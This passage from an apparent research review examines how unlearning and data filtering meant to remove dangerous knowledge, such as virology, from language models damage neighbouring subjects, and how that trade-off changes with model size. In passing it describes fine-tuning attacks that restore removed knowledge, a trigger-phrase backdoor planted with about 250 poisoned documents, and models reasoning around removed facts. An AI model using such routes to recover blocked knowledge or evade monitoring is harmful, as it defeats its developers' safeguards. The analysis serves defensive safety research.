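| After SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| After RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
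| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU had the best separation of the four methods, but only half that of the reference model. Its separation was 0.31 lower, with 0.15 due to lower helpfulness and 0.16 to remaining harmfulness. Only the loss of helpfulness is collateral damage, so the separate helpfulness and harmfulness scores are more informative than the difference between them.

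The reference model was at least as helpful as the model trained on both halves, so the harmless uses evidently did not depend on the harmful examples. A better method could in principle have avoided the loss of helpfulness.

The choice of concept also affected the results. On Llama, "automation" was among the three worst-separated concepts for all four unlearning methods, but on the smaller Qwen model it was among the three best-separated for three of the four. A method that leaves neighbouring concepts intact for one target in one model may damage them for another target or model.

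ConceptGuard probably understates the damage to harmless uses that a developer did not anticipate, because all four methods trained on the harmless halves to preserve them, and Kale and Harris derived their test questions from the same texts. They also warn that a model might tell the halves apart by style, since a different model wrote each half. They left out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism, and did not test relearning.

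*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a way to look for damage without listing neighbouring concepts in advance. A language model takes keywords from the text to be forgotten and writes harmless questions around them. If the text explains how to mix two substances into a bomb, the questions might cover mixing ingredients for a cake, or ordinary facts about either substance. A tester then compares the target model's answers before and after unlearning. This can reveal lost knowledge that shares words with the forgotten text but not its topic.

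### Harmless questions that mention the target

A model can also know the answer to a harmless question but get it wrong because the question contains a word from the target domain. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points across MMLU and almost 30 in college biology, close to guessing. On the standard questions, RMU had lowered accuracy by one point overall.

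A similar problem occurred with TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. When asked about a forgotten author and a retained one together, a model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten author often refused to answer about either.

*RA²* (2026) separates general utility from forget-adjacent utility. General utility is measured on tasks far from the forgotten subject, and forget-adjacent utility is measured on harmless tasks whose prompts touch on it. General utility can stay high while forget-adjacent utility falls. Forget-adjacent utility is the more useful measure for a vaccine laboratory, because its ordinary questions constantly mention viruses.

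Fixed test questions can also mislead when they are too easy to recognise. Thaker and colleagues showed that a keyword search for authors' names solves TOFU almost perfectly without changing the model. Another method used a classifier that perfectly separated forgotten from retained subjects, but it did so by detecting the word "college" in the heading above each question. Without the heading, it did worse than chance. A tester should therefore hold some questions back and vary their format.

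### A fair comparison

A comparison of collateral damage should hold the effect on the target concept equal, as Wybitul and colleagues did. For non-learnability, that effect is the model's resistance to learning the concept, not its score on the concept before an attack.

Glarou and Jaggi instead set token filtering to a strength that gave about the same general loss as DETER, then compared resistance. This shows how much resistance each method provides at a given general loss, but the biology results then come from models with unequal resistance. A developer who needs a particular level of resistance would want the damage measured at that level. If exact matching is impractical, researchers can train each method at several strengths and plot adjacent damage against resistance.

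The adjacent domain used for testing should not be used to train the defence. A method that trains on biology text to preserve biology may well succeed, but testing it on biology gives little evidence about neighbouring subjects the developer forgot to include. The tester should also choose the test material independently of the developer's filter. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that they used one classifier to select both their training documents and their general test documents, so its errors may affect both sets.

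Results should appear in order of how close each subject is to the target. In the DETER experiments, Glarou and Jaggi divided the subjects on bioRxiv into eight close to medicine, such as immunology and physiology, and 18 others. At every model size, suppression did more damage on the test of the eight close subjects than on their other biology tests. A single biology score would have hidden this difference. The tester has to fix the order beforehand, perhaps by measuring how similar each subject's texts are to the target's, to avoid calling whichever subject showed the most damage the closest.

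Finally, the comparison needs a reference model that never saw the target data but otherwise had the same training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) explains why. If the forgotten and retained material overlap, forgetting one may unavoidably weaken the other. With a reference model, the damage divides into

unavoidable loss = loss of the reference model − loss of an ordinary model

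excess loss = loss of the protected model − loss of the reference model

A model trained on filtered data is the natural reference, but most filters also remove harmless text, which makes the unavoidable loss look too large. Training a second large model also takes a lot of compute. Thaker and colleagues suggest studying the removal of material learned in fine-tuning, where retraining is practical. Kale and Harris did this in ConceptGuard. The drawback is that knowledge from a short fine-tuning run may be less entangled with the rest of the network than knowledge from pretraining.

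The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer wants to block virology and has two methods, A and B. With either method, an attacker needs 2 million tokens of virology text to reach a specified level of ability. The table shows how much each method raises loss compared with an ordinary model.

| Test material | Share of general test | Reference model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
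| Immunology | 2% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Rest of biology | 8% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 90% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| General average | 100% | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The methods tie on the target and on the general average. For method B, the average is

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.042

In immunology, however, the excess loss is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 for method A and 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 for method B. Most of the test is outside biology, where method B does less damage than method A, so the overall result hides the greater damage method B does to immunology.

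The DETER models with separate and shared optimiser records are a real case of nearly the same thing.

Converting the losses into training compute, as Roland and colleagues did with their compute ratio, makes different subjects easier to compare. Testing both exam answers and running text also helps, because in the smallest DETER model the two tests gave different results on whether biology or medicine was damaged more.

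### Learning the subject next door

None of these tests measures trainability, the capacity to learn harmless material later. To measure it, a tester has to fine-tune the protected model on a harmless adjacent subject and count how much text the model needs to learn it.

A simple count would mix two things, because a damaged model starts further behind. The tester can separate them by recording

- catch-up, the tokens the protected model needs to reach the ordinary model's starting loss on the adjacent subject
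- further learning, the tokens it needs from there to a lower loss, fixed in advance.

Suppose the developer in the example fine-tunes all the models on immunology papers. These numbers, in millions of tokens, are also invented.

| | Ordinary model | Reference model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Further learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Method A barely harms immunology at release, but it makes the model take five times as long to learn more of it. Method B does severe damage at release that further training easily repairs. A is therefore better for someone who uses the model as released, and B is better for a laboratory that plans to train it on its own immunology data.

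Evaluators should train each model at its own best learning rate, as attackers do in tests of resistance. They should also report the slowdowns on the target and on the adjacent subject separately, because a ratio can look good when neither has changed much in the intended direction, as sometimes happened with the relative immunisation ratio.

After training the model on a neighbouring concept, the tester should measure the target again, since learning the neighbour can teach the model some of the target. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* warns that fine-tuning on retained data alone may introduce knowledge of the forgotten data, even in a model that never saw it. *BLUR* (2025) provides fine-tuning texts graded by their relevance to the forgotten subject, none of which contains the answers to the test questions. These texts are meant to test whether forgotten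 knowledge returns, but a tester could use similar sets to measure how learning speed changes with distance from the target.

The trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* allows any harmless dataset, and the tests of RepNoise, TAR, BECON and SDD all used material far from the target. Tamirisa and colleagues did test their TAR models on the target subjects after training them on economics. The biosecurity score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent, and the chemical security score fell slightly, so this unrelated training did not undo the protection.

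Henderson and colleagues came closest to measuring whether the damage is specific, because their two tasks used the same biographies, but they included the harmless task in training. Zheng and Yeh, and later Abdalla and colleagues, fine-tuned protected image generators on objects other than the blocked one, but did not rank those objects by their similarity to it.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how fast a protected language model learns a held-out adjacent subject when fine-tuned on it, although one could easily have been overlooked in an appendix. The experiment would take little work, because it only requires repeating Glarou and Jaggi's attack with biology papers instead of medical ones.

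## Whether the trade-off worsens as models grow

To test whether collateral damage grows with model size, researchers have to apply the same method to models of several sizes. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, Glarou and Jaggi, and Shilov and colleagues all trained such a series, while Wybitul and colleagues used one size.

In the rows from Glarou and Jaggi, resistance is the number of medical tokens an attacker needed, and adjacent damage is the rise in loss on biology exam answers.

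| Case | Sizes | Resistance, smallest to largest | Adjacent damage, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 61M to 1.8B | Attackers needed a falling share of pretraining compute | Biology loss at each size, but no stated trend |
| Filtering alone (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113M to 1,030M | 0.13M to 0.10M | 0.49 to 0.44 |
| Token filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113M to 1,030M | 0.16M to 0.23M | 0.80 to 1.01 |
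| Filtering, then RMU (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113M to 1,030M | 0.17M to 0.15M | 0.96 to 1.13 |
| DETER (Glarou and Jaggi) | 113M to 1,030M | 0.39M to 2.09M | 1.01 to 0.59 |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | 8M to 64M, and 254M | Leakage fell from 8M to 64M; fine-tuning attack at 254M only | 254M only |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 50M to 5B | Less recovery from a fixed amount of fine-tuning | No separate test |
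| Six entanglement models (Wybitul and colleagues) | 254M | No test | One size only |

The models tested differ in size by a factor of more than 600, and most of the experiments include some measure of resistance. But only Glarou and Jaggi report how much damage to the closest subject changed with size. The experiments on image generators, linear models and finished chat models have no comparable measurements across sizes. Maiwald and colleagues tested protein models of many sizes, but their result is an average over proteins of all kinds.

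### The one series of biology results

The damage grows with model size for some of the four methods that Glarou and Jaggi tested, but not for others. They also compared the methods against only one unfiltered model at each size. If that model happened to be unusually good at biology, every method would look more harmful at that size. Differences between the unfiltered models may partly explain why all four methods did less damage at 224 million parameters than at 113 million.

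Subtracting the damage from filtering alone removes the unfiltered model from the comparison. RMU's added damage then rises with model size, from 0.47 to 0.48, 0.61 and 0.69. Token filtering's added damage stays at about 0.31 for the first three sizes and reaches 0.57 at the fourth, where Glarou and Jaggi removed 20 per cent of tokens instead of 15. DETER's added damage falls at every step, although suppression was weaker at the last one.

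Chance variation in the model with filtering alone would move all three results in the same direction, so it cannot explain why RMU's added damage rose while DETER's fell. Glarou and Jaggi chose RMU's settings separately for each size, looking for the most resistance among settings with broadly similar general performance, so some of the rise may come from those choices. The effect of size seems to depend on the method, but the evidence comes from one pretraining run per model and one pair of subjects.

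### Superposition and width

One reason to expect less damage in larger models is that they have more room to represent different subjects separately. A network's width is the number of activations each layer passes to the next. The network represents each feature it has learned to recognise, such as French text or a mention of a cell membrane, roughly as a direction in the space of possible activations.

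A network of width m can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that stored more than m features by letting the features' directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works well when only a few features are active at once.

Let wᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be how active the feature is. If the network reads feature i by taking the dot product of its activations with wᵢ, it gets

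aᵢ + sum over the other active features j of aⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)

The sum is interference. For random directions in a model of width m, the square of each dot product averages 1/m, so k other features with an activity of 1 produce interference of typical size √(k/m). With 50 such features, the typical interference would fall from 0.28 in Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, which had a width of 640, to 0.17 in their largest, which had a width of 1,664.

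Greater width should also reduce accidental damage from removing a feature. If a developer deletes the target's direction from the activations, a retained feature whose direction has cosine c with the target's loses a fraction c² of its strength. For random directions in a model of width m, this fraction averages 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that overlaps in open-weight language models do shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m.

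But extra width does not remove the overlap between medicine and biology that comes from shared content. If c is 0.7 because two features share meaning, deleting one removes 49 per cent of the other's strength at any width. Greater width may still help with related features that are distinct. In the toy models, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring directions if there was not. A larger model might therefore separate a drug's medical uses from its chemistry, while both subjects still rely on the same idea of a molecule.

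More capacity could also weaken a defence. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a large model trained on unfiltered text might have room to learn medicine while still satisfying the suppression objective, so that the knowledge survives the suppression. They see a possible sign of this in their attacks, where models with token filtering matched the DETER models' loss on medical questions sooner at 1,030 million parameters than at 521 million. However, both methods used different settings at the two sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity.

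Wybitul and colleagues found that less entangled models suffered less collateral damage when made to forget biology, so it matters how entanglement changes with model size. Their entanglement scores require only a model's activations on sample texts, so researchers could calculate them for existing models of different sizes.

### Languages that share a model

Research on multilingual models provides better evidence about crowding, because a model that learns many languages has to fit them all into the same weights. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2023), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared models that translate between many languages with models trained on a single pair. For each pair they calculated

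(loss of the single-pair model − loss of the multilingual model) / loss of the single-pair model

The result is negative if the other languages interfered and positive if they helped. Severe interference occurred mainly when the model was very small for the amount of training text. Standard models with fewer than a billion parameters largely avoided it. Model size, the amount of data and each language pair's share of that data mattered much more than how similar the languages were.

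Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) extended this work to general language models in *ATLAS*, with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They estimated that a developer can double the number of languages without losing performance by using a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then has 83 per cent as much text as before, but the text in other languages and the larger model make up the difference.

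These studies are reassuring about learning many subjects together, but they are weaker evidence about removing one. Interference may fall because a larger model stores languages more separately, in which case removing one should do less damage. It may also fall because training on one language improves performance on the others more, and removing it would then undo that improvement. Joint-training loss can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would have to remove one language from models of several sizes and test its closest relative, for example by removing Spanish and testing Portuguese.

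The amount of training data relative to model size also matters for open-weight models. The experiments that tested filtering, DETER and GRAM across model sizes used roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 2,000 per parameter. A small model trained on that much data may have much less spare capacity than an experimental model of the same size.

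### Learning from the text a filter misses

One reason to expect the trade-off to worsen is that a large model may need little text to learn a concept. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them. If larger models learn more from each example, a filter that is accurate enough for a small model may let through too much text for a large one.

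In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents to the training data to teach models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Shilov and colleagues infer that developers of larger models will need increasingly accurate filters.

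Suppose a training collection contains a million documents about the target and the filter catches 99 per cent of them, missing 10,000. If the collection grows tenfold, the same filter misses 100,000. To miss only 250 of the ten million target documents, it would have to catch 99.9975 per cent. A developer who lowers the threshold to get closer to that figure will discard much more harmless text, probably mostly from adjacent subjects. The damage to biology could therefore grow with model size even if larger models kept biology and medicine further apart.

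However, the poisoning result is weak evidence about knowledge. The 250 documents all taught one simple association between a phrase and a behaviour, whereas virology consists of thousands of facts and methods. A few hundred missed documents would cover only some of them. Filtering experiments so far also suggest the opposite trend. Rathi and Radford's filters made mistakes at every model size, yet the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the filtered subject as size increased.

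Label accuracy still mattered in those experiments. When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some token labels, even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. They warn that the benefit of filtering could grow with model size at first, then shrink once models can learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that get through.

### Working out what was removed

A model might also recover missing knowledge by reasoning from what it kept. If facts A and B together imply a dangerous fact C, a capable model can deduce C even after a developer removes it. The developer could prevent this by also removing A or B, which is collateral damage, or by weakening the model's ability to reason, which would do far more damage. The developer could also train the model to reason normally except about A and B, but networks tend to learn simple rules, so this exception would probably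 be easy to undo or would spread to other subjects.

According to this argument, the damage needed to block C grows with the model's ability to reason. Suppose C follows from A and B, from A and D, or from E and F. If a weak model can use only the first route, removing A is enough. If a stronger model can use all three, the developer has to remove at least two facts, such as A and E. Longer chains of reasoning would open more routes, and the developer would have to remove at least one fact from each.

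Language models can make inferences of this kind. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although the fine-tuning text never named it. This ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns, so most filtering experiments may reveal little about this problem because they use small models.

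The argument is strongest for facts that follow from general principles, but much of experimental biology does not follow from principles a model could keep. A model may know how viruses enter cells and still be unable to deduce which mutation makes a particular virus spread faster, because that had to be found by experiment. Removing a collection of such results might do little damage to related knowledge.

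Filtering also has some value even if a model can work out the missing knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues announced GRAM in an online post, where a commenter argues that a model would have to process perhaps millions of tokens to derive dangerous instructions from virology papers given to it. A company hosting the model could notice this material and intervene, according to the commenter. Rathi and Radford similarly expect that a model without the knowledge would need to reason about it at length in writing, which would give monitoring software more to detect.

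Monitoring offers no protection once a developer publishes the weights. Extra computation is still needed, but the amount may shrink, since a stronger model may need fewer papers and reasoning steps to reach the same answer.

### Further behind, but more capable

As with GRAM, a larger filtered model can know more about the target than a smaller filtered one, even if it falls further behind an ordinary model of its own size.

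Suppose the loss of ordinary models on the target is A × C^(−α), where C is the training compute, and the loss of filtered models is B × C^(−β). Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improved more slowly on medicine, so β is smaller than α. The compute an ordinary model would need to match a filtered one is

C_b = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

and the slowdown is

C / C_b = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

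Both quantities grow with C as long as β is above zero. If β is half of α, training with 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. An ordinary model then needs ten times as much compute as before to match the filtered model on the target.

Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters had a slowdown of about 30. Assuming compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, this model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. If a subject becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, filtering may delay when models reach that level but not prevent it.

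How much resistance grows with model size also depends on the unit used to measure it. From Glarou and Jaggi's smallest DETER model to their largest, the attacker's medical text increased about fivefold, while pretraining text increased ninefold, so the attack text fell from 0.017 to 0.010 per cent of the pretraining text. The attack's total compute rose nearly 50-fold, because larger models also need more compute per token. Even so, fine-tuning the largest model would take only about a minute on a modern graphics processor.

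Even if the rise in biology loss stays constant as models grow, it can represent a growing waste of compute, because further improvements take more compute as the loss falls. If α is 0.05, a rise from 3.0 to 3.1 means the model performs like one trained with about 1/1.9 of the compute, and a rise from 2.5 to 2.6 means about 1/2.2. For a biologist choosing between models, though, a large model with damaged biology knowledge may still be better than a small undamaged one.

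### How far the tests are from frontier models

The largest model in any of these series is GRAM's, with 5 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of training text. Developers of the strongest closed models generally do not publish their sizes, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It was released in 2024, and frontier models have advanced a long way since then. Training the Llama model took more than 10,000 times as much compute as training GRAM's largest model, and about 300,000 times as much as training Glarou and Jaggi's.

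GRAM's series spans a hundredfold range of model sizes, so its trends deserve some weight. The biology figures span only a ninefold range, and the largest Llama 3.1 model is nearly 400 times the size of the largest model they cover. Each method has only four biology figures, and these depend too much on settings that changed, so they can't support extrapolating that far.

Frontier models are also trained under different conditions from the models in these experiments. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with language models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they point out that such a gap becomes harder to find as the trained model grows. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to label its text. Shilov and colleagues used a simpler network design than the now common mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some parts of the network.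 Biology also made up almost 4 per cent of their training text, probably more than a dangerous subject would.

Frontier developers also train their models further to follow instructions and solve problems. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects. The extra training may also improve a model's ability to reason from the facts it retains, and the loss on ordinary text would not necessarily reflect that improvement.
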